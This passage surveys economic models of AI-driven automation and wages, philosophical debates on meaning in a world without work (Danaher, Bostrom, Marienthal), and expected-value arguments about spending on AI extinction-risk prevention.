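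"At risk" meant that machines would be able to do the job, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many of these jobs employers would automate. Some of the tasks they listed as hard for computers have proved harder than others. They thought a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's to make a subtle joke, and developers later gave language models something close to that by training them on the internet. Handling objects in a cluttered home has turned out to be harder to automate than writing.

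Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept the same general approach but questioned Frey and Osborne's assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. They used a survey of individual workers' tasks and found that many people in supposedly high-risk occupations also do things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. They estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were automatable. The average across the 21 countries they studied was also 9 per cent, with a range from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. According to GeekWire, a later OECD working paper put about 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries at high risk.

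The lower figure could understate job losses, because a job can count as safe even if a machine can do most of it. If software takes over nine tenths of what ten people do, one person can do the rest, and the employer may keep only that person. Both estimates also depend on opinions from 2013 about what machines could do, so they are of little use for judging the effects of AGI.

Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons why even automatable jobs might survive. Firms adopt new technology slowly because of economic, legal and social obstacles. Workers can switch to other tasks. New technology also creates jobs, both in producing it and in the firms it makes more competitive.

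### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known model of how tasks move between people and machines in a series of papers from 2016 on. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Three forces determine the demand for labour.

Displacement lowers it, because workers who lose their tasks crowd into the ones that remain. The productivity effect raises it, because people spend what they save on other things, as in the compensation argument. The size of this effect depends on how much the machine saves. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims clerk who costs £30,000 a year. If the machine costs £29,000, the insurer and its customers have only £1,000 more to spend elsewhere, and the clerk still needs a job. If it costs £3,000, they have £27,000 more. Workers as a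 group are therefore most at risk from machines that are only slightly cheaper than they are. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* similarly argues that, as long as AI cannot do everything, workers gain more if it is far better than they are at the jobs it takes.

The third force is the invention of new tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain that researchers in this model can automate old tasks or discover new ones. If they do both at the same pace, the fraction of tasks done by machines and the labour share both stay constant. This fits most of the twentieth century, when the American labour share was fairly stable.

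The result depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks, at least for a while. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that this advantage would last. It breaks work down into very small operations, such as recalling a theory or reading a facial expression, and argues that new jobs only combine old operations in new ways. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, typing, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. If machines could do every such operation, they could also do every new job as soon as it appeared. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, adds that few people can invent new tasks or products, and that AI can already out-innovate them in some areas.

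### Growth limited by its slowest tasks

Aghion and colleagues examine what happens while people can still do some work that machines cannot. They start from an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Farming and manufacturing had become far more productive, but their share of the economy had shrunk because their products became cheap and people spent more of their income on services that were hard to make more productive. Growth therefore depends more on essential activities that improve slowly than on what an economy does well.

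An economy with two tasks shows how strong this effect can be. Machines do one task, in quantity M, and people do the other, in quantity H. The tasks have equal weight, and total output is

Y = 2 / (1/M + 1/H)

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the two tasks are poor substitutes for each other. If the price of one rises by 1 per cent relative to the other, buyers reduce its relative quantity by only half a per cent. The price of each task equals what its last unit adds to output. H stays at 1 throughout.

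| Machine output (M) | Total output | Workers' share of income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| unlimited | 2 | 100% | 2 |

Raising machine output a hundredfold does not quite double total output. The workers' income almost quadruples, even though they do the same work as before, because their task is now the scarce one. The machine owners' income falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

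Aghion and colleagues apply the same idea to an economy with many tasks, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, but in their simulation workers still earn about two thirds of all income, and the economy grows at a steady rate. This result requires that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, that machines never take over all of them, and that automation is not too fast compared with investment.

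These limits on growth may be a long way off, because people can concentrate on whatever tasks remain. A formula in Korinek and Suh's paper gives the highest output per worker that unlimited machines would allow. With an elasticity of 0.5, this maximum is 4 times what people could produce without any automation if half of all tasks are automated, 100 times if 90 per cent are, and 10,000 times if 99 per cent are.

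### When wages rise and then collapse

If the machines in the two-task economy can also do the human task, the 100 units of machine work and one unit of human work can go into either task, and the economy puts 50.5 units into each. Output rises from 1.98 to 50.5. But a unit of human work now adds no more than a unit of machine work, so workers' income falls from 1.96 to 0.5, about 1 per cent of the total. After that, doubling the number of machines nearly doubles output, but wages stay at 0.5 however many machines there are.

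Korinek and Suh show that wages can collapse before machines can do every task. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the tasks needing the least are automated first as computing power grows. As long as there are enough machines to do all the automated tasks, people do only the remaining tasks, and their labour is scarce and well paid. Once there are too few machines for all the tasks they can do, some people work at the same tasks as machines, and everyone's wage equals the cost of using a machine for the same work. In one example with ten units of machines for every unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

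Investment works against this fall, because it adds machines and makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain too complex to automate, Korinek and Suh's formulas and their assumed values give these long-run results:

| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
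| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | wages collapse and stay low |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a point, and then quickly becomes bad for them. That point depends on how much people save and how productive machines are.

In Korinek and Suh's model, if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse no matter how much people save. They think such a limit is possible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. They simulate full automation within 5 years and within 20, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the five-year simulation, wages collapse after about three years. With the starting values they chose, wages fall to a little over a third of their initial level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year.

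In another simulation, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years, but many harder ones remain. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it otherwise could.

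These results assume that all workers have the same skills. If skills differ, automation reaches workers one after another, and a shrinking group of the most skilled may earn more and more while everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

### What a replaceable worker can earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, studies wages after AGI has arrived. He assumes that machines can do any work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, a person can then earn no more than it would cost to have computers do the same work, and that cost is what the computing power could earn in other uses.

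Restrepo argues that machines would eventually do at least part of every kind of work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality and live performance, might remain entirely human because the economy can grow without more of it. Fortune (2026) presented this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo wrote only that much of today's work may never be. Pay in jobs that remained human would be lower than the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, since otherwise employers would automate them.

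In this model the labour share falls towards zero because computing power grows and human capacity does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, and that this total might one day reach 10⁵⁴. The present total would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If machines needed as much computing power as a brain does, human work would keep much of its value for some time after AGI arrived. But machines may need far less for many tasks, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

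How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of computing power, machines take over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can automate a whole group of tasks at once, and the wages of the people who did them may drop suddenly.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as in an economy with no computers at all. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they would have in that economy. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh because the baseline excludes the machines that raise wages before full automation. In the two-task economy, a worker without machines would divide the day between the tasks and produce 0.5. That equals the wage after full automation, but it is only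 about a quarter of the wage just before, when machines did one task and workers were scarce. Workers in the zone could not earn today's wages without today's machines.

People often argue from trade theory that there will always be paid work for humans. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. The AGI might still benefit from trading with people, because time it spends on one job is time it can't spend on another. Suppose a computer can draft 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons in an hour, and a person can do one of either. The computer is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. The computer's owner therefore gains by hiring the person to teach for anything less than the value of ten contracts. Economists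 say the person has a comparative advantage in teaching.

The argument correctly shows that people could still do something useful as long as computing power is limited, but not that they could live on what they earned. If contracts become very cheap, the pay for ten of them may not buy a meal, just as a horse's work came to be worth less than its feed.

Resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, make this outcome more likely because machines and people compete for them. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their most optimistic scenario, in which some tasks always remain for people, wages peak after about ten years and labour is no longer scarce after 25. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are limited, since people in the zone without AGI would have to compete for them with the rest of the economy. He expects AGI to increase the supply of some of these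 resources, including land and energy, which would limit the damage. Whether people could live on their wages therefore depends on the cost of food, housing and energy as well as on what machines can do.

### The case for and against explosive growth

If machines could do all the work, slowly improving human labour would no longer limit economic growth. Aghion and colleagues examine both growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite and growth that becomes infinite on a particular date.

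Automating all production can cause the milder kind. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each one produces. If people invest a fifth of output and A is 0.5, the stock of machines grows by 10 per cent a year before wear and tear. If better technology doubles A, the growth rate rises to 20 per cent. If machines also do all the research, growth in A and growth in K speed each other up, and in the equations output can become infinite in a finite time.

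Full automation may not even be necessary if tasks are better substitutes for one another. For an elasticity of 1, Korinek and Suh find that growth explodes when

(share of research automated) / (share of production not automated × (1 − θ)) > 1

Here θ measures how past discoveries affect research. It is zero if they have no effect and negative if they make new discoveries harder. If θ is −1 and machines do half of the research, growth explodes once they do more than three quarters of production. Aghion and colleagues find that if the elasticity is below 1, any remaining human task prevents the explosion. Whether growth explodes therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, and today's economic data may be a poor guide to its value after AGI.

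When growth is explosive in Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise without limit along with output because better technology makes everyone's work more productive, even though labour's share of income falls.

The main argument against an explosion is that something essential would fail to improve. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power stations, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. They also note that computers became about 10¹¹ times as fast after the Second World War without economic growth accelerating. Good ideas may also run out, as Thorstad argued. Incentives could fail too, because if each invention is replaced almost immediately, nobody profits from it for long, and firms will stop paying for any research that still needs people.

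In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) look for evidence in American economic history. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Much of the benefit of automation therefore comes from giving tasks to machines that improve quickly. But they find that growth accelerates only slowly even when machines do most tasks, because the tasks people still do limit overall growth. Their numbers are preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks were automated.

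Growth does not explode in Restrepo's model, even though machines do all the research. In the long run, output grows at the rate g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 per cent a year. The growth rate stays constant because Restrepo assumes g is fixed. If people instead spent a constant share of output on building computers, better technology would make computing power grow faster, which would speed up research further. His equations would then give infinite output in finite time.

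The economist William Nordhaus suggested in 2015 that an approaching economic singularity should show up in ordinary statistics. He reasoned that a singularity would require information technology to be a good substitute for other goods and for labour. In that case, people should spend a growing share of their income on information technology as it gets cheaper, capital's share of income should rise, and productivity growth should accelerate. Nordhaus found that capital's share was rising but productivity growth was not accelerating, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

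These tests are better at detecting an explosion that has begun than at predicting one. In the two-task economy, the labour share rises until machines can do the human task, so anyone watching for a rise in capital's share would have no warning.

### A boom that shrinks the economy

Most of these models assume that somebody keeps investing in machines. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (first circulated in 2015, with another version in 2020), describes how automation could undermine that investment. In their model, smart machines can raise output at first and later reduce it, leaving everyone worse off in the long run.

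The reason is that people save out of their wages when young and spend their savings when old. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each generation saves half of its wages, and these savings pay for all the machines the next generation works with. Output is proportional to K^a, where K is the stock of machines and a is the share of income that goes to their owners. Output starts at 100, and then new software raises a from 0.3 to 0.8.

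| Generation | Output | Wages | Savings for the next generation's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| First after it | 245 | 49 | 24 |
| Second | 184 | 37 | 18 |
| Third | 146 | 29 | 15 |
| Sixth | 93 | 19 | 9 |
| Long run | 58 | 12 | 6 |

Output more than doubles at first, but most of the gain goes to the old people who own the machines, and they spend it. The young earn less than their parents did, so they save less, which leaves their children with fewer machines to work with. By the sixth generation, the economy produces less than it did before the new software arrived.

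This decline happens because all investment comes out of wages. Korinek and Suh assume instead that households also save part of the income from their machines, so automation leads to more investment. In reality, companies reinvest profits and rich people leave fortunes to their children, so a decline as severe as the one in the table is unlikely. A milder decline is possible if the owners of machines spend much more of their income than workers did. Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline, but cruder measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting the supply of labour, can make it worse.

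## 2016 to 2026: what a life without work would lack

In several of the economic models, wages collapse while output soars. If society shared that output, everyone could have a secure and comfortable income without working. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), John Danaher, who writes on law and the ethics of technology, sets aside how to share the output fairly and asks what people would do with their lives in that situation. By work he means activity people do for pay or in the hope of pay, so raising your own children doesn't count.

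### Four goods besides money

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog describe four things people get from jobs besides pay. Excellence means developing a skill and achieving something with it. Social contribution means being useful to other people. Community means doing things with others on fairly free and equal terms, and recognition means having other people's regard. Gheaus and Herzog chose these four because very many people want them and cannot buy them.

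A job can provide some of the four goods without the others. A gravedigger makes an important contribution but may have no colleagues and get no thanks. Before the 2008 crash, some people in finance had skilled, sociable and admired jobs that did more harm than good. It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether each of the four goods requires a paid job.

Excellence mainly takes time. Gheaus and Herzog tie it to jobs because paid work takes up so much of adult life that few people can master anything else, especially if they also have a family to look after. Without jobs, people would have more time to master other things. They also wouldn't need to be better than machines to achieve excellence. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still spend years studying the game. But jobs also provide structure, such as a teacher, a deadline and a reason to turn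 up on bad days, which amateurs have to arrange for themselves.

People don't need paid work to find community either, since a choir or a football team is also a joint project. The legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, whom Gheaus and Herzog quote, calls the workplace the most important place where adults cooperate outside the family. But many workplaces are bad at providing community, because it is hard to feel like an equal of someone who can dismiss you. Recognition depends on what a society admires. People now get most of it through their jobs, but European aristocrats once looked down on those who had to earn a living.

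Contribution is the hardest benefit of work to replace. Much of it is already unpaid, as when people care for relatives, but it requires somebody who would be worse off without the help. A nurse with a secure income could give up her job and volunteer at a hospice, but if machines already gave the patients better care than she could, she would have little to contribute beyond her company.

How much this matters depends on why people want to work. *Good Work*, a paper that criticises Gheaus and Herzog, treats contribution as special among the goods of work. It argues that in most cases people want the other goods only if they also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. That seems too strong, since plenty of people enjoy being good at something regardless of who benefits. But many would find their skill less satisfying if it made no difference to anyone.

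Gheaus and Herzog think that a basic income, or much shorter working hours, would make it less important for jobs to provide these goods. They have in mind people who can afford to leave a labour market that still needs workers. Such people can easily find something useful to do, but they might not be able to under full automation.

### What joblessness does to people

Justice Everywhere's *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, a plainer version of the argument by Gheaus, describes the four goods as things people miss when they are unemployed for a long time. Social scientists have studied that experience since the 1930s.

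The classic study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single textile factory, which closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published it in 1933. Their team kept files on all 478 families, asked villagers to record how they spent each day, and timed how fast people walked down the main street. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men walked slowly, stopped often and had trouble saying what they had done all day. Women, who still had households to run, moved faster.

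Jahoda later concluded that a job provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a social position, and a reason to be active. Most of these resemble the goods that Gheaus and Herzog list, but their list does not include daily structure, which the men of Marienthal most obviously lacked.

The villagers were also very poor. Families the researchers classed as unbroken had nearly twice as much money per head as those classed as apathetic, so the study cannot separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann tried to separate the two in 1998, using German survey data collected from the same people every year from 1984 to 1989. They compared each man's satisfaction with life with and without a job, allowing for changes in his income. The loss of income explained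 only a small part of the fall in satisfaction, so a secure income would not have made these men as satisfied as they were in work.

People who were dissatisfied without a job might not have been dissatisfied in a society without jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* points out that modern societies expect adults to work. Unemployed people often feel ashamed of failing to do what everyone else is doing. Using a British survey, Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed, which suggests that the lack of a job was not the only cause of their unhappiness.

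Retirement allows a better test, because retired people have no job and nobody expects them to have one. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used German survey data to follow people into retirement. Those who retired from a job were about as satisfied with life as before. Those who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied, although they had no more to do and no new colleagues. The obvious explanation is that they were no longer expected to work.

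So much of the harm of unemployment comes from living in a society that expects people to work. But retirement, like unemployment, is an imperfect model of a world without work. Most pensioners can look back on decades of employment, and many are useful to their families and neighbours. Nobody has observed a large population that never expected to work and whose help no one needed.

Another British study suggests that people may need very little paid work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed about 70,000 people between 2009 and 2018. Those who moved from unemployment into a job of up to eight hours a week had better mental health, and longer hours brought no clear further gain. Eight hours is less than the fifteen-hour week Keynes proposed for people who could not bear to be idle. The short jobs may have helped partly because they let people say they were employed, which would matter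 less if few people had jobs.

### The case against jobs

Evidence that unemployment harms people does not show that jobs are good for them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that employers hold power over their staff that people would not tolerate from a government. *The Case Against Work*, Danaher's essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives examples: searches of workers' bags, drug tests, shifts that change at short notice, and an insurance company that paid staff a bonus for proving they had slept enough. Even if an employer never abuses this power, staff must still try to please someone who could, and some philosophers regard that in itself as a loss of freedom.

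Defenders of the present system reply that workers can leave and that the law protects them. Anderson answers that most people who leave one job must find another, often with a similar boss, and that many workers do not know their legal rights or are afraid to use them.

Danaher's broader claim, which he calls the structural badness thesis, is that labour markets in rich countries have settled into a pattern that is bad for most workers and is getting worse. He accepts that some people love their jobs, and he does not think that work is bad by nature. Companies outsource tasks such as payroll and security to firms that often employ people on short contracts with few benefits. Software makes this easier because it lets companies monitor people they do not employ. Work also takes over people's free time, as when students choose hobbies that will impress employers.

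The hobbies show why he thinks the problem is hard to reform. A student who adds voluntary work to her CV gets ahead of the others. Once they have all done the same, nobody is ahead and everybody has less free time. Anyone who stops will fall behind, so individuals cannot fix this by choosing better. A writer on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2026) likewise blames bad work largely on employers' control over what jobs are like. If people have a right to good work, the writer concludes, one or two policies will not be enough, and economic institutions will have to change fundamentally.

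Even if that is right, it is a weak reason to prefer abolishing jobs to improving them. A society that gave everyone a comfortable income would already have made a more fundamental change than most labour reformers propose. It would also have removed much of what Anderson objects to, because people who can afford to resign have less to fear from a boss. Danaher (2019) acknowledges in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that anyone who accepts only the structural complaint might sensibly try to slow automation and reform work instead. So he recognises that he must also show that life without jobs would be better.

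### When machines do the rest as well

He calls it naive to hope that people with secure incomes and free time would do what they most want to do, because machines able to replace most workers would not be limited to the jobs people dislike. They would also be better than people at scientific discovery and relieving suffering, which are among the things people might have turned to instead. Even where machines only helped, they might do so much that the result was hardly a human achievement, as when a volunteer's only part in running a food bank is to approve an AI's plan.

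In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, a summary of his 2019 book, Danaher adds that automation outside work can distract and manipulate people and make the world harder to understand. This threatens their achievements and their agency, meaning their ability to act on their own judgement.

Danaher considers two solutions. In one, the "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to keep up with machines and continue making discoveries. Chalmers preferred something similar, but Danaher has doubts. The technology may come too late or never. If it worked, people would be useful to employers again and could end up back in the jobs he wants them to escape. The Dublin Review of Books reports that he also thinks it would make people too dependent on technology.

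Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave useful tasks to machines and spend their time on games, friends and family. He takes his idea of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits. A game has a goal that makes sense without the rules, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient way to reach it, which in golf would be carrying the ball there by hand, and the players accept the rules because they make the game possible. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no larger purpose. Many crafts are already close to being games in this sense, since nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand.

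He argues mainly that games let people master a craft. Skilled craftspeople are absorbed in what they do and care about doing it well for its own sake, but the need to sell their products pushes them towards cheap and mediocre work. In a world of games they could ignore the market. He also argues that people would be freer, because someone who has to please employers and customers is not living entirely as she chooses.

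Craftspeople are an awkward example for Danaher, however. A furniture maker may not care much about money, but she usually cares whether anyone will sit on the chair. Under Danaher's definition the chair's usefulness doesn't matter, so in the game she would still use her skill but lose part of her reason for using it.

Danaher has several replies to the charge that such a life would be impoverished. People already give up some good things to have others, and there is no agreed ranking of these goods. The skills and friendships that people form in games are real. People might even have a duty to withdraw from activities that machines do better. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same reasoning could apply to medicine or research. This last reply may well be correct, but it shows only that people ought to accept the loss.

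Others fear that people would become isolated, like the *hikikomori*, young people in Japan who rarely leave their homes. Danaher answers that jobs take people away from friends and family, and that withdrawal looks selfish only while others still have to work. This is a fair point, but the men of Marienthal also had more time for other people and saw less of them. Danaher admits that players would still compete for fame and status, which could spoil the games much as money does, but he thinks removing the pressure to earn money would help.

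*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees with Danaher that automation takes away a source of achievement, but rejects games as the remedy. It argues that life without wage work would lose certain sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough in other ways. This position is more modest than Danaher's and easier to defend, because it does not require one kind of activity to replace everything work provided.

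### When even leisure loses its point

In Danaher's future, people who want to be fit still have to exercise. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. The first, shallow redundancy, means that machines do the jobs. Bostrom considers this fairly easy to deal with if schools and society prepare people for leisure instead of employment and encourage interests such as art, sport, nature and conversation.

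Deep redundancy means machines also make effort in leisure unnecessary. Tiny robots could keep your body fit while you slept, and AI could edit your brain so that you knew Italian without studying it. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* gives Bostrom's hardest example, parenthood. If an AI nanny would bring up a child better than its parents could, the parents seem to have a reason to hand the child over.

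Bostrom gives several answers. People could enjoy far more pleasure than they do now, and much richer experiences of beauty. They could also have what he calls artificial purpose, by taking on challenges invented by them or their machines. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* mentions settling a new planet and rebuilding civilisation there from scratch. Some purposes also depend on who carries them out. If your friend wants you to come to her wedding, a machine cannot go in your place. The same point weakens the example of the nanny, since many children would presumably want their own parents.

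Artificial purposes can work even if everyone knows that machines could do the task instantly. People climb mountains that have a railway to the top, and for most of them the railway does not spoil the climb. However, they cannot pretend that anyone needed them to climb it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that a civilisation this advanced could remove feelings of boredom and meaninglessness. The worry is that people's lives might still lack meaning, even if they felt wonderful. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that such lives would lack meaning on the theory of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, which says that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate what is good, and develops his own theory, on which a life can be meaningful without producing any good.

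Hammerton finds the theory plausible but complains that Bostrom never properly defends it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, so nobody can say whether the exchange is worth making. Deep redundancy is much further off than mass unemployment, because it would take technology that can rewrite bodies and brains, while more ordinary software and robots could eliminate most jobs.

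### Boredom and dependence

Philosophers argued about leisure long before modern AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the German Marxist Ernst Bloch feared in *The Principle of Hope* (1954) that people without work would suffer from existential boredom, and Hans Jonas replied that boredom would not be a serious problem.

Bloch defended utopia and hoped that people would learn to use free time well. *Utopismo e Antiutopismo, em Bloch e Jonas* (Valverde, 2020) suggests that leisure itself may have troubled Jonas most, and that he pictured utopia as a society full of people with nothing to do. Valverde sides firmly with Bloch, so his account of Jonas is not neutral. But Jonas did argue in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that a hobby stops being spontaneous once people need it to fill their lives, and that it lacks the seriousness of a task that has to be done.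 If Jonas is right, the problem with Danaher's games is that they would no longer be a break from anything.

Another worry is that people would lose the ability to look after themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "enfeeblement", and the philosopher Shannon Vallor writes of "de-skilling". It could happen even to people who are content. Someone who always follows an AI system's advice gets little practice at making decisions, and may eventually be unable to tell when the advice is bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore urges people to stay skilful and knowledgeable while they develop AI.

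Games would preserve some skills, but not necessarily the ones people would need if the machines failed or began to act against their interests. A society of chess players and blacksmiths could be happy and accomplished even if nobody in it understood its power stations. Danaher's condition that games serve no larger purpose makes this problem worse. People who practised so that they could take over from the machines would not be playing a game by his definition, because their practice would be useful, and there might be a good case for paying them.

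## 2019 to 2026: do distant and uncertain scenarios deserve attention now?

Training people to take over from machines that might fail is a form of insurance, which requires resources now and may never be needed. People usually judge whether such insurance is worthwhile by multiplying the size of the possible loss by its probability. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million deaths, not counting future generations.

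That figure alone does not justify spending anything, because the money is wasted unless it makes the disaster less likely. Suppose a billion-dollar research programme would cut the risk by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent. It would save 800,000 lives in expectation and cost $1,250 per life, less than the best health charities spend to save one. If the programme has only one chance in a thousand of working, the expected cost rises to $1.25 million per life. Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth.

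Counting future generations greatly increases the number of people a distant scenario could affect. If the population stays at eight billion for another million years and people live to 80, about 100 trillion more people will be born.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, people alive today | Expected lives saved, counting 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10 billion |
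| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 100 |

In the middle column, ordinary good deeds soon outweigh very small reductions, but in the right-hand column even a one-in-a-billion reduction outweighs almost anything a person can do for the living.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, there is some benefit so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept this. The standard problem case is a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to create a vast number of happy lives. However little you believe him, he can name a number big enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

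The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson conceded in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a certain, modest one looks absurd, but argued that the alternatives are worse. In one of his arguments, most people would give up saving one life for certain to get a 90 per cent chance of saving ten. They would presumably also prefer an 81 per cent chance of saving a hundred to that, and so on, with each step cutting the probability by a tenth and multiplying the lives saved by ten. After 130 steps, the chance is about one in a million and the number of lives is 1 followed by 130 zeros. Anyone who denies that this last option is better than saving one life for certain must either say at which step a tenfold gain stopped being worth the slightly lower probability, or accept that each option can be better than the one before without the last being better than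 the first.

Another argument is an objection to avoiding fanaticism by holding that extra good counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it. On this view, the choice between two charities today could depend on how well people lived in ancient India, which seems irrelevant.

Some philosophers reply that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. This deals with the stranger but is risky as a general policy. If each of ten thousand laboratories has a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, each could ignore its own risk, though together they create a risk of about 0.5 per cent. Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2024) argued that the general principle behind the ancient India argument is inconsistent with fanaticism itself. He found that narrower versions of the principle still support fanaticism, and that every consistent position is strange. The ladder depends on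 prizes of unlimited size. Its last rung involves far more people than there are atoms in the observable universe, so someone who thinks the possible good is finite can stop at an earlier rung.

The dispute matters less for AI than it may seem, because a probability of 0.1 per cent is not tiny by everyday standards. An American's chance of dying on the roads in a given year is about a tenth of that, 0.01 per cent, and most people still consider seat belts a reasonable precaution.

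Müller (2025), in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?*, calls the choice between present and distant problems a false dilemma, because any rational agent considers both. He argues that the only serious case for putting one first assumes that the long term is ethically very different and that we should be fanatical about it. He finds little support for either assumption and recommends returning to the normal balancing of expected utility. But expected utility without an upper limit leads to fanaticism, so Müller needs to either limit value or discount small chances, and both options face the difficulties Wilkinson describes.

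### What follows without counting future people

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Cutting a 0.1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that kills all Americans by a tenth would save 34,000 American lives in expectation, worth at least $340 billion by that standard. This figure leaves out foreigners and future generations, so the case for safety research doesn't depend on the far future.

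The case for delaying advanced AI is less secure because it is possible to be too cautious, as Müller observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would result in six million more deaths. If the delay eliminated a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, it would save eight million lives in expectation and be just about worthwhile. If it only halved that risk, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented. But if the risk is 10 per cent, halving it would save 400 million lives in expectation.

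If we count 100 trillion future people, a year's delay seems trivial, so a pause is justified even if the risk is low. People who care only about those now alive need a much better estimate of the risk before they can support a pause.

### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that interest in superintelligence draws scarce attention away from biased algorithms or lost jobs. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar concern. One pointed out that superintelligence is easy to talk about because writers have told such good stories about it, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

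*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to give some attention to extinction, but it does not show whether doing so takes attention away from other problems.

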